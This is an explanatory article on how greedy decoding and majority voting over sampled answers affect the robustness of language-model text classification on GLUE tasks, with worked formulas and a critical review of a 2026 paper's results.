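# Greedy versus sampled decoding and the robustness of language-model text classification

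## Classifying text with a generative model: decoding and robustness

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. For years the usual tool was a network with one output per category. A large language model instead generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It classifies by writing the name of a category, which a short program then reads. A decoder uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

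A classifier is robust if its labels stay correct when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the decoding method affects robustness, and that a label chosen by vote from ten sampled answers is more likely to stay correct after rewording than a single greedy label.

### From a review to a written answer

Take the sentence "The film is slow, but its last hour is worth the wait." A prompt puts an instruction before it ("Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word.") and a cue such as "Sentiment:" after it. From the prompt the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the version with a temperature $T$, where $u_i$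 is the logit of token $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

The table applies this to four candidate first tokens. The logits are invented, and the rest of the vocabulary is ignored for simplicity.

| First token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.7, then top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| negative | 1.79 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
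| mixed | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, but the order of the tokens never changes. Greedy decoding depends only on that order. At step $t$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, it picks

$$y_t = \arg\max_w \; p(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here that is "positive" in every column. The decoder appends the token and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. People call this mode "temperature 0", although the softmax formula is undefined at $T = 0$. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the largest logit, and software treats the setting as greedy. In exact arithmetic the same prompt always gives the same greedy answer, but on real servers the answer sometimes varies. Beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and returns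 the most probable one it finds, is also deterministic.

Sampling draws from the column instead. At $T = 0.7$ the review gets "negative" as its first token in 28% of draws, with nothing about the review having changed. Top-p sampling first cuts off the improbable tokens. It keeps the smallest set $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and divides by their sum so that they add up to 1 again:

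$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V^{(p)}} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in V^{(p)}, \qquad p'_i = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With $p = 0.9$, "positive" and "negative" have a combined probability of only 0.87, so the method also keeps "mixed", which brings the total to 0.98, and discards "The". Holtzman and colleagues devised the method for open-ended writing such as stories, where thousands of individually unlikely tokens together create a real chance of nonsense. In classification, the discarded token may be harmless. "The", for example, could have begun the valid answer "The review is positive".

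A single random draw is a poor way to choose a label, so researchers usually draw several and count. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this majority vote for reasoning problems, where different chains of steps can end in the same answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the rule with the reading of the answer made explicit. For $K$ sampled answers $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)}$ and a set of labels $A$,

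$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\phi(y^{(k)}) = a\right]$$

where $\phi$ reads a label from an answer and the bracket counts 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not. Suppose ten draws from the last column of the table give six times "positive", three times "negative" and once "mixed". The vote returns "positive", the same label as greedy decoding. Another ten draws could split five to five, and the formula does not settle ties.

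### Reading the label

The function $\phi$ is the label-extraction rule. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, define it as a map from any string of tokens to either a label or a parse failure. In a task with two labels, for example, the output "Mixed" is a parse failure. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, counted such outputs as wrong, as when the model wrote "hamburger" where the options were "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". T5 never did this in practice, but it had been trained on the tasks themselves, and a model given only an instruction is less constrained to answer with one of the labels.

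Models vary widely in how often they give replies that can't be read as a label. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the reach of cultural norms, extracts the label in one task by taking the word after "Label:", or by searching for keywords if that field is missing. Of 21 models, 17 gave no unreadable replies on any task. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, found 9 unreadable replies among 38,377 documents for gpt-oss-20b and 2,771 (about 7%) for Mistral 7B. Excluding the unreadable replies raised Mistral's accuracy by roughly three points, so its original score partly measured how well it followed instructions.

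Dwivedi and Soni report a much larger effect. They found that on 200 news articles, a faulty parser lowered Llama 3.3 70B's measured F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 206%. A score can't fall by more than 100% of its original value, so this percentage must be relative to the lowered score. They blame labels buried in explanatory sentences, but the parser they print searches for each label anywhere in the reply, so it would find those labels. It would, however, misread a reply like "not positive" as "positive".

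The extraction rule also affects the two decoders unequally. One "mixed" among ten samples doesn't change the predicted label if the other nine contain a clear winner, but a "mixed" from greedy decoding is an error.

### Four tasks from GLUE

The sentences in the decoding comparison come from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Four of these tasks are relevant here. The examples below are shortened from real items in the appendix of *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*.

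| Task | What the classifier decides | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | Fincher "artfully bends technical know-how to the service of psychological insight" | positive |
| MNLI | Does a premise entail a hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | Premise: a speaker recalls the St. Louis Cardinals as mostly a losing team. Hypothesis: they have always won. | contradiction |
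| QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | "Where did Jebe die?", with a sentence placing his death on the road back to Samarkand | entailment (yes) |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | What made a person desirable in ancient Rome? How does a beginner join an IT company? | not duplicate |

GLUE is old by the standards of the field but still in use. *LiME* (2026), a paper on training one model for many tasks, evaluates on 872 sentences for SST-2, 5,463 pairs for QNLI and 40,430 pairs for QQP. A difference of one percentage point on the SST-2 set is about nine sentences.

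### Changing the text without changing the label

A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the correct label alone. Joshi and colleagues use three kinds, and the film review can illustrate each of them:

- Paraphrase: "Although the film moves slowly, the final hour repays your patience."
- Small lexical change: "The movie is slow, but its last hour is worth the wait."
- Adversarial rewording: "Nobody would call the film quick, yet not one minute spent waiting for its last hour is wasted."

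The adversarial version is still positive, but it is full of words that usually appear in complaints. Joshi and colleagues create adversarial versions by asking a language model for rewrites that keep the label but are meant to confuse a classifier. In older work, "adversarial" often refers to a harsher method, in which a program tries edits against an actual model until the prediction changes. One such attack changed the prediction for an SST-2 sentence from positive to negative just by misspelling "bubble" as "bybble".

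The reordered review "The last hour is worth the wait, but the film is slow" makes the same two claims as the original in almost the same words, but many readers would call it negative. If the test set still labels it positive, the scoring counts a correct negative answer as an error and rewards a model that ignores word order. Someone therefore has to check that the original label still applies after the change.

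Human checking removes many attacked examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, ran automatic attacks on GLUE items and kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on its label and that label matched the original. The paper reports that around 90% of attack outputs changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but its detailed breakdown is milder. About 60–80% of the examples were discarded before annotation because they did not fool all three of the models used or because they altered too many words. Of the rest, 30–40% failed for lack of agreement and 20–30% because the label had changed. In a sample from *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts for sentiment and abuse detection, crowd workers judged that 65–69% kept their original label, which suggests a similar rate of label change. So perhaps a quarter to a third of unchecked attacks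 carry a wrong label. Gentle paraphrases should keep the right label more often, but these figures do not measure them.

Rewording can more easily change the correct label in tasks with two texts. A reworded film review has to keep its tone, whereas a reworded question in a QQP pair has to keep its relation to the other question. In *Adversarial GLUE*, the filters rejected 96% of successful attacks on QQP and 86% on SST-2. Even so, one QQP example in the benchmark's glossary replaces "influenced your life" with "infected your life" and keeps the label "equivalent", which seems too lenient.

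The question annotators are given also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking whether an edit preserves the meaning, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words but mean different things. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses a narrower test that fits classification better, which is whether a human reader would still assign the original class. Joshi and colleagues mention filtering their paraphrases by either a high entailment score or human verification. The entailment score is a much weaker check, because it comes from a classifier that rewording can also fool.

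### The text and the instruction

Dwivedi and Soni write a prompt as an instruction, then any worked examples, then the text to be classified. Robustness to rewording concerns only the text, but changing the other parts can change many labels even when the texts stay the same. In their experiment, adding one worked example raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.53 to 0.86 on the same 200 articles. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, gpt-oss-20b rejected 37%, 52% or 59% of a set of documents that belonged to none of the categories, depending on which of three prompts it received. The T5 researchers, by contrast, found that the wording of their task prefix had little effect, though again on a model trained for those tasks.

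A study that rewords the instruction thus measures sensitivity to prompts. Its numbers are no substitute for a test that rewords the review.

### Accuracy and flips

Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the label a classifier gives to text $x$, by greedy decoding or by vote, and let $x'_i$ be a perturbed version of the text $x_i$, whose correct label is $y_i$. For $N$ texts,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{perturbed accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x'_i) = y_i]$$

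$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x'_i)]$$

The two accuracies can differ widely. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ELECTRA's average score fell from 93 on GLUE to 42 on *Adversarial GLUE*, and DeBERTa's fell from 93 to 61. These were 2021 models tested on texts selected because they had fooled similar models, so the drop is close to a worst case and is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary rewording.

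The flip rate needs no correct labels at all, and that is its weakness. Here are three imaginary sentiment classifiers on four reviews, each with its label before and after a rewording:

| Review | Correct label | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive → positive | positive → positive | positive → negative |
| 2 | positive | negative → negative | positive → positive | negative → positive |
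| 3 | negative | negative → negative | negative → negative | negative → positive |
| 4 | negative | positive → positive | negative → positive | positive → negative |
| Clean accuracy | | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Perturbed accuracy | | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Flip rate | | 0% | 25% | 100% |

Classifier A never changes a label but is wrong half the time. Classifier B changes one label and is still more accurate than A on both sets of texts. Classifier C changes every label, yet its accuracy stays the same because its new errors and new correct answers cancel out. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025), a study of prompt layout, captures such changes by counting separately the predictions that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is the first share minus the second. Any score calculated from accuracies alone, including the robustness ratio of Joshi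 and colleagues (average perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy), does not reflect flips that cancel out.

A sampled label can change between two runs on an identical text, so some of the flips would have occurred without any rewording. By contrast, a program that answers "not duplicate" to every QQP pair has a flip rate of zero under any perturbation. In the QQP data that Wang, Singh and colleagues describe, 63% of the pairs are not duplicates, so the program would also be right 63% of the time.

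## The 2026 comparison of greedy and sampled answers on GLUE

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues argue that making a language model return exactly the same output every time it receives the same prompt is a poor default. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which regards variation in the output as a bug, published a way to remove it in 2025. On ordinary servers, the output can vary even with greedy decoding. These servers process requests from many users in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

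### The case against a single answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a greedy answer is only one point in that distribution. Joshi and colleagues claim that looking only at greedy answers rewards memorised benchmark items in evaluation, hides some abilities, reduces many possible lines of reasoning to one, and misses rare harmful answers in safety tests. The GLUE experiment is their evidence for the claim about memorisation. They still accept deterministic output for debugging, for checking that a software update has not changed old behaviour, and for some kinds of reinforcement learning.

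The 2026 paper compares scoring a model on its single greedy answer to the way researchers once used GLUE. Each model gave one label per item, and the benchmark averaged the results into one score. Within about two years the best models matched or passed the estimated human score. Later studies found that models had learned shortcuts, such as relying on telltale wording in the test items, and that modest rewording could make accuracy drop sharply. The paper argues that scoring a generative model on one greedy answer repeats the mistake, because the score depends on reproducing one fixed output.

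The analogy between greedy decoding and overfitting to GLUE is loose. GLUE scores became misleading because people tuned models against a fixed test set, which happens during training. Joshi and colleagues use models that are already trained and change only how the answer is chosen. Their results could show that voting over sampled answers is more robust to rewording, but they can't show that greedy decoding makes a model memorise anything.

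The experiment also has little bearing on Thinking Machines Lab's method, because it compares greedy decoding with voting, regardless of how the server handles rounding. The company's method keeps the arithmetic the same from run to run. An operator using it can still sample with a stored random seed, and a vote over ten samples would then be as repeatable as a greedy answer. The paper distinguishes randomness in the decoder from randomness in the hardware at the start, but its GLUE section treats greedy decoding and the company's method as the same thing.

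### Test sets, models and decoders

For each of the four tasks (MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2), the 2026 comparison starts with a held-out "test (or dev) set", presumably the development set, because GLUE does not publish its test labels. It also uses three altered sets made from the original items, and each altered item keeps its original label.

| Set | How the authors make it | How they check the label |
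|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | A paraphrase model writes two or three new versions of each item. In tasks with two texts, it rewords one or both. | By a high entailment score or human verification, which they give as examples |
| Perturbed | They swap synonyms, change the tense, turn active sentences into passive ones or slightly reorder the words. | No check described |
| Adversarial | A language model rewrites the item under an instruction to keep the label but confuse a classifier, for example through different connectives and a new order of information. | "Filtered for correctness", with no method given |

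The paper doesn't name the paraphrase model or the model behind the adversarial rewrites, and it doesn't report how many items the filters removed. Even the small edits in the perturbed set seem to risk making labels wrong. In an MNLI pair, a report of last year's final may entail "The team won the cup" but not "The team will win the cup", so a change of tense would leave the pair with a wrong label. Such errors lower the accuracy of both decoders, which receive the same texts, so they don't obviously explain an advantage of voting. But they make the absolute ratios hard to interpret.

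The experiment covers 17 models. The open ones are LLaMA-2 (7B and 13B), LLaMA-3 ("7B", 8B and 70B), Vicuna-7B, Gemma 2 (9B and 27B), Mistral-7B, Mixtral (8×7B and 8×22B) and Phi-2, where B means billions of parameters. The others are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, "Claude" and "DeepSeek". The versions identified in the paper date from 2024 or earlier, so these models are now at least two years old.

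Every prompt contains a description of the task and asks for an answer in a restricted format, such as a choice between A, B and C. With such a format the whole answer may be one letter. The two decoding modes are:

- **Greedy:** temperature 0 and one answer per text.
- **Vote:** ten sampled answers per text, with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9 as the example settings.

The paper gives no rule for tied votes and doesn't explain how it counts unreadable answers. Both omissions affect the comparison, because ties arise only under voting and unreadable answers hurt greedy decoding more.

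### The robustness ratio by hand

Let $A$ be the accuracy on one set. For a task $t$, a model $m$ and a decoding mode $d$, Joshi and colleagues define the robustness ratio as

$$R_t^{(d)}(m) = \frac{A_{t,\text{para}}^{(d)}(m) + A_{t,\text{pert}}^{(d)}(m) + A_{t,\text{adv}}^{(d)}(m)}{3\,A_{t,\text{orig}}^{(d)}(m)}$$

This is the mean accuracy on the three altered sets, divided by the accuracy on the original set under the same decoder. The decoding gap is the difference between the two ratios:

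$$G_t(m) = R_t^{(\text{vote})}(m) - R_t^{(\text{greedy})}(m)$$

A positive gap means that the model keeps more of its accuracy under voting. Here is a calculation with invented accuracies for one model on one task:

| | Greedy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrased | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Perturbed | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the three altered sets | 0.75 | 0.80 |
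| Robustness ratio | 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 |

Rewording lowers this model's accuracy by a sixth with greedy decoding and by a ninth with voting, a difference of about 0.056. Because clean accuracy is 0.90 with both decoders, voting gives about five more correct labels per 100 reworded texts (0.056 × 0.90 = 0.05).

Dividing by the original accuracy is meant to separate a model's stability from its skill, so a weak model that loses little accuracy can score higher than a strong model that loses more. A ratio of 1 means that average accuracy on the altered texts equals the original accuracy, and the ratio exceeds 1 if the model does better on the altered texts. The three altered sets count equally, so a large advantage on adversarial texts alone can produce the same gap as a small advantage on all three.

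### Results for the 17 models

A heatmap shows the 136 ratios (17 models, four tasks and two decoders), and a separate plot for each model shows the spread of its ratios. The ranges below come from the captions of those plots. Each covers the four tasks, and the models are in order of their largest gap.

| Model | Ratio with vote | Ratio with greedy | Decoding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.89–0.96 (see below) | 0.74–0.79 | 0.06–0.18 |
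| Phi-2 | 0.86–0.98 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.10–0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87–0.93 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.04–0.16 |
| DeepSeek | 0.85–0.93 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.05–0.16 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.81–0.89 | 0.72–0.86 | slightly negative to 0.15 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 0.84–0.95 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.03–0.15 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.84–0.94 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.03–0.14 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.84–0.96 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.04–0.13 |
| Claude | 0.85–0.91 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.05–0.12 |
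| GPT-3.5 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.06–0.11 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.82–0.90 | 0.78–0.87 | −0.04 to 0.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.86–0.90 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.02–0.10 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.83–0.95 | 0.77–0.84 | often 0.05–0.10 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.82–0.91 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.00–0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84–0.89 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.05–0.09 |
| "LLaMA-3 7B" | 0.83–0.90 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.06–0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.78–0.90 | 0.77–0.84 | slightly negative to 0.06 |

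Taken at face value, these effects are large. If GPT-4o labels 90% of the original texts correctly under both decoders, its largest gap corresponds to about 14 more correct labels per 100 altered texts with sampling. The model and its probabilities stay the same, so the entire improvement comes from drawing ten answers and counting them.

Voting has a higher ratio than greedy decoding in almost all of the 68 combinations of model and task. According to the captions, greedy decoding has the higher ratio in three combinations and the two are equal in one. Mixtral-8×7B on QNLI may be another exception, since its ratio is 0.83 with voting and as high as 0.84 with greedy decoding. The 68 results are not independent, because the models share the same altered texts and several belong to the same family. One flaw in the test sets or the scoring program could affect them all.

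The clearest exception is Vicuna-7B on SST-2, where greedy decoding reaches 0.85–0.87 and voting 0.82–0.84, a difference the paper reports as 0.03–0.04. On the other tasks, voting raises Vicuna's ratio from 0.83 to 0.88 on MNLI, from 0.78 to 0.87 on QQP and from 0.79 to 0.90 on QNLI. The paper suggests that Vicuna is "better calibrated" on sentiment under greedy decoding, but reports no measurement of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

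Mistral-7B also does marginally better with greedy decoding on SST-2. LLaMA-2 7B does slightly better with it on one task, not named in the caption, and Gemma-2 9B has a gap of about zero on one task. The three models with a reversal all have about seven billion parameters. Small size alone can't explain the reversals, because Phi-2 is smaller and has some of the largest gaps in favour of voting.

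Joshi and colleagues see a benefit from scale within model families. With voting, the range for LLaMA-2 rises from 0.81–0.89 at 7B to 0.84–0.94 at 13B. The greedy ratios offer much weaker support. They are 0.75–0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.76–0.84 for the smaller GPT-4o mini, and 0.74–0.83 for LLaMA-3 70B. All the greedy ratios, from Phi-2 to GPT-4o, lie between 0.72 and 0.87. Either greedy robustness barely depends on the model, which would be surprising, or the ratio does not capture the differences.

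The gap is not larger for stronger models either. LLaMA-3 8B and Phi-2 have larger maximum gaps than GPT-4o or Claude, and GPT-4o mini has one of the smallest. The caption for Gemma-2 9B nevertheless describes its gains as somewhat smaller than those of leading proprietary models.

The paper's summary of the heatmap is also confusing. It says that sampling shows the models' competence to be broader, and their brittleness "more severe", than a single answer suggests. But a higher robustness ratio means less brittleness, so nearly all of the paper's results contradict the claim about brittleness.

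### Results by task

The captions give the ratio with voting on each task for six models. The averages in the last row use the midpoint wherever the paper gives a range.

| Model | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
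| Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.89–0.93 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The task averages lie within 0.04 of each other. Differences between models on the same task are much larger, at about 0.14 on both QQP and QNLI. SST-2 has a slightly higher average than the other tasks, as one might expect of the only task with a single text to reword, but Vicuna has its lowest ratio there. The smaller Mixtral model is much better than the larger one on MNLI but much worse on QNLI. It's hard to think of a property of the tasks that would explain this reversal.

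The order of the tasks by decoding gap also varies from model to model. SST-2 has both the largest gap (nearly 0.18, for LLaMA-3 8B) and the only two reversals reported with a named task. GPT-4o gains most on QNLI and SST-2, GPT-3.5 on QQP and MNLI, LLaMA-2 13B on MNLI and QNLI, and LLaMA-3 70B on SST-2 and QQP. These results therefore give no rule for deciding which tasks merit the extra computation of a vote.

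The 2026 comparison reports wider spreads on MNLI and QQP for several models, including Claude and DeepSeek, and interprets them as greater sensitivity to the kind of rewording. However, the plots combine differences between paraphrased, perturbed and adversarial texts with differences between random subsets of the items. A wide spread could mean that adversarial texts are much harder than paraphrases, or just that the subsets were small. The captions don't separate the three kinds of rewording, so readers can't tell from them whether voting helps with ordinary paraphrases or mainly with adversarial texts.

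### Errors and omissions in the reporting

Some of the numbers contradict each other. For LLaMA-3 8B, the paper gives a range of 0.89–0.96 with voting but lists 0.80 for QQP and 0.86 for QNLI. For Mixtral-8×22B, it lists 0.90 on SST-2 with voting and at most 0.82 on any task with greedy decoding. The gap on SST-2 must be at least 0.08, but the paper gives a gap of 0.03–0.06. The ranges for both Mixtral models end at 0.95, although the highest ratio listed for a task is 0.92 for the smaller model and 0.93 for the larger. Rounding can't account for discrepancies of this size. They don't reverse the overall direction of the results, but they make it unwise to rely on any single value.

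The list of models has problems too. It contains both a "LLaMA-3 7B" and a LLaMA-3 8B, and the authors compare the former with LLaMA-2 7B as a model of the same size. Meta released Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and no official 7B version is publicly known. The entry may be a mislabelled model or a duplicate of the 8B one, but the two rows have different results, so a typing error alone doesn't explain it. "Claude" and "DeepSeek" are whole model families, and nobody can repeat those runs without knowing the versions. The authors say they took the list from their "FRACTURE analysis", which is not in their references.

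The GLUE section also lacks most of what a reader would need to check the ratios:

- the number of items in each set
- the full prompts
- the accuracies behind the ratios
- confidence intervals
- a link to code or data.

The missing accuracies are the most serious omission. Without them, a reader can't tell how much of a gap comes from better labels on the altered texts and how much from a difference on the originals. The paper also omits the GLUE results for two other recorded measures, how often the ten samples disagreed and the entropy of their labels (how evenly the votes are spread). Readers could have used these numbers to check directly whether the samples varied enough for a vote to make such a difference.

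The size of the sets determines how much of the pattern could be chance. For an accuracy of 0.8 on the 872 sentences of the usual SST-2 evaluation set, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{872}} \approx 0.014$$

With 200 sentences it would be 0.028. A decoding gap involves several accuracies on related texts, so its error is different, but it should be of a similar order. Chance could then easily produce the marginal reversal for Mistral, and perhaps Vicuna's, but it would not produce gaps of 0.16.

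The 2026 comparison probably used subsets of the GLUE data. The usual evaluation sets for SST-2, QNLI and QQP contain 46,765 items in total. If each item has five versions (the original, two paraphrases, one perturbed and one adversarial) and each version needs one greedy and ten sampled answers, a single model has to produce about 2.6 million answers. Seventeen models would produce about 44 million, before counting MNLI. A run of that size is possible, but researchers who had done it would have good reason to mention it.

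Other parts of the paper raise doubt about whether all its results were measured. A figure caption in the later experiment on sentiment and sarcasm contains the word "Placeholder". A table of reasoning results refers to its "simulated values", and the caption of a table on harmful answers describes a pattern "in our simulations". The authors don't explain what they simulated. No such wording appears in the GLUE section, and it would be unfair to conclude that its numbers are invented. But the paper should have clearly marked which results were measured and which were simulated or provisional.

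Raapid, a company with which one author is affiliated, has a web page for the paper by Joshi and colleagues that lists a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, from volume 37 of the AAAI conference proceedings. This DOI is not evidence that reviewers have examined the GLUE experiment, because the volume appears to date from 2023, before several of the tested models existed. The page also carries an unrelated summary about symbolic reasoning in healthcare.

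### The limitations that the authors state

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that other models and tasks might give different numbers, that they tried only a small range of temperatures, top-p values and sample counts, and that the results are a snapshot because providers keep changing their models and servers. They write that their claims concern the direction of the effect, not its exact size. This caution is sensible given the contradictions in the captions. However, they also say that a single low-randomness answer "consistently" hides behaviour, which the three reversals on GLUE do not support.

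They also concede that test items may have been in the models' training data, which is a particular concern for GLUE. For their sentiment and sarcasm experiment, they chose a newer dataset because models may have memorised heavily used ones such as SST-2 and MNLI. Memorised originals would raise the clean accuracy and so lower the robustness ratio. Since both decoders use the same model, contamination alone is no reason to expect a gap between them, but it may explain part of the drop seen with both.

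Their list omits the tenfold difference in the number of answers and the risk of wrong labels in the altered sets. For future work, however, they call for confidence intervals and recommend that benchmark releases include each input's individual sampled outputs. If they published their own ten sampled answers and the greedy answer for every GLUE item, other researchers could recalculate all 136 ratios and count how often the vote changed a label.

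## Single-token labels: what sampling and voting can change

With the restricted answer format that Joshi and colleagues use, the first token is often the whole label. When it is, a vote over enough samples returns the greedy label, before and after rewording. A vote over only ten samples approximates the greedy label but can differ from it by chance.

### Why the vote converges to the greedy label

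Suppose every label is a single token and the model outputs nothing else. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that temperature and top-p act only after the model has computed its logits, and do not change its weights or knowledge. Greedy decoding returns the token with the largest logit, called token 1 here. Sampling takes three steps.

**Temperature.** Let $p_1$ and $p_j$ be the probabilities of token 1 and any other token at $T = 1$. At temperature $T$ their ratio becomes

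$$\frac{p_1(T)}{p_j(T)} = \exp\left(\frac{u_1 - u_j}{T}\right) = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

Because $u_1$ is larger than $u_j$, this exceeds 1 for every positive $T$, so no temperature reverses the order.

Top-p sampling discards only the least probable tokens, so it always keeps the most probable one. Rescaling the remaining probabilities doesn't change their order. The same is true of top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

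Token 1 is therefore the most likely result of each draw. As the number of independent draws grows, each token's share of the votes approaches its probability by the law of large numbers, so token 1 eventually leads and stays ahead.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the last step for any set of answers with a unique most probable one. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses random draws to approximate a distribution. That distribution, which the paper calls the "true" answer distribution, is the model's own, and its most probable answer can be wrong.

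The proof uses no property of the text, so it applies to a paraphrase as well as to the original. A paraphrase changes the logits and may change which label has the highest logit. If it does, the greedy label and the label that the vote converges to both change to that new label. With enough samples, clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the robustness ratio are therefore the same under both decoders, and the decoding gap is zero.

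If rewording makes a wrong label the most likely one, voting over more samples lowers accuracy. In a two-label task where each sample has a 40% chance of being right, a vote of ten is right about 27% of the time and a vote of 100 about 2%. Bay and Yearick call this anti-scaling. With two labels, a very large vote is right exactly when a single sample is right more than half the time.

Their data also include 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy of the vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, although at least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so these results illustrate how votes converge in general, not the single-token case.

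### When only one label is left to draw

The settings in the 2026 comparison, a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, often leave nothing to vote on. Take two labels that share all the probability, and let $p$ be the raw probability (at $T = 1$) of the preferred one. Temperature changes it to

$$q = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Top-p removes the other label as soon as $q$ reaches 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1. Because temperature raises the odds to the power $1/T$, the raw odds must be at least

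$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 9^{0.7} \approx 4.66, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.823$$

From a raw probability of about 0.823 upwards, every draw gives the preferred label. Ten samples then produce ten copies of the greedy answer.

This threshold assumes that the software applies temperature before top-p. vLLM, a widely used open-source library for running language models, does so. It divides the logits by the temperature, applies the min-p filter if the user has set one, then applies top-k and top-p, and draws a token. For greedy decoding, it directly picks the token with the largest logit, and it treats any temperature below 0.00001 as greedy.

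Unlike vLLM, llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, applies top-p before temperature by default, according to Ewerlof's *Sampling args in llama-server*. With this order, top-p removes the second label only when the first label's raw probability reaches 0.9. At 0.85, vLLM's order leaves only the first label, while llama.cpp's still gives the second in about 8% of draws. A majority vote over ten samples would almost never return the second label, so the order matters mainly when taking a single sample. Joshi and colleagues do not say which inference software they used for GLUE.

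### The noise in a vote of ten

Below the threshold both labels remain, and the vote can go wrong by chance. Take a raw probability of 0.57. A temperature of 0.7 sharpens it to about 0.60, and top-p removes nothing. The preferred label wins outright with six or more of the ten votes, and wins half of the five-five ties if a coin flip decides them:

$$\sum_{j=6}^{10} \binom{10}{j} 0.6^j\, 0.4^{10-j} + \frac{1}{2}\binom{10}{5} 0.6^5\, 0.4^5 \approx 0.633 + 0.100 = 0.733$$

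The vote thus returns the preferred label about 73% of the time, while greedy decoding returns it every time with a tenth as many answers. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities, with temperature applied before top-p and ties broken by a coin flip.

| Raw probability of the preferred label | Probability in each draw | Vote of ten returns it | Greedy returns it |
|---|---|---|---|
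| 0.52 | 0.53 | 57% | 100% |
| 0.57 | 0.60 | 73% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 81% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 91% | 100% |
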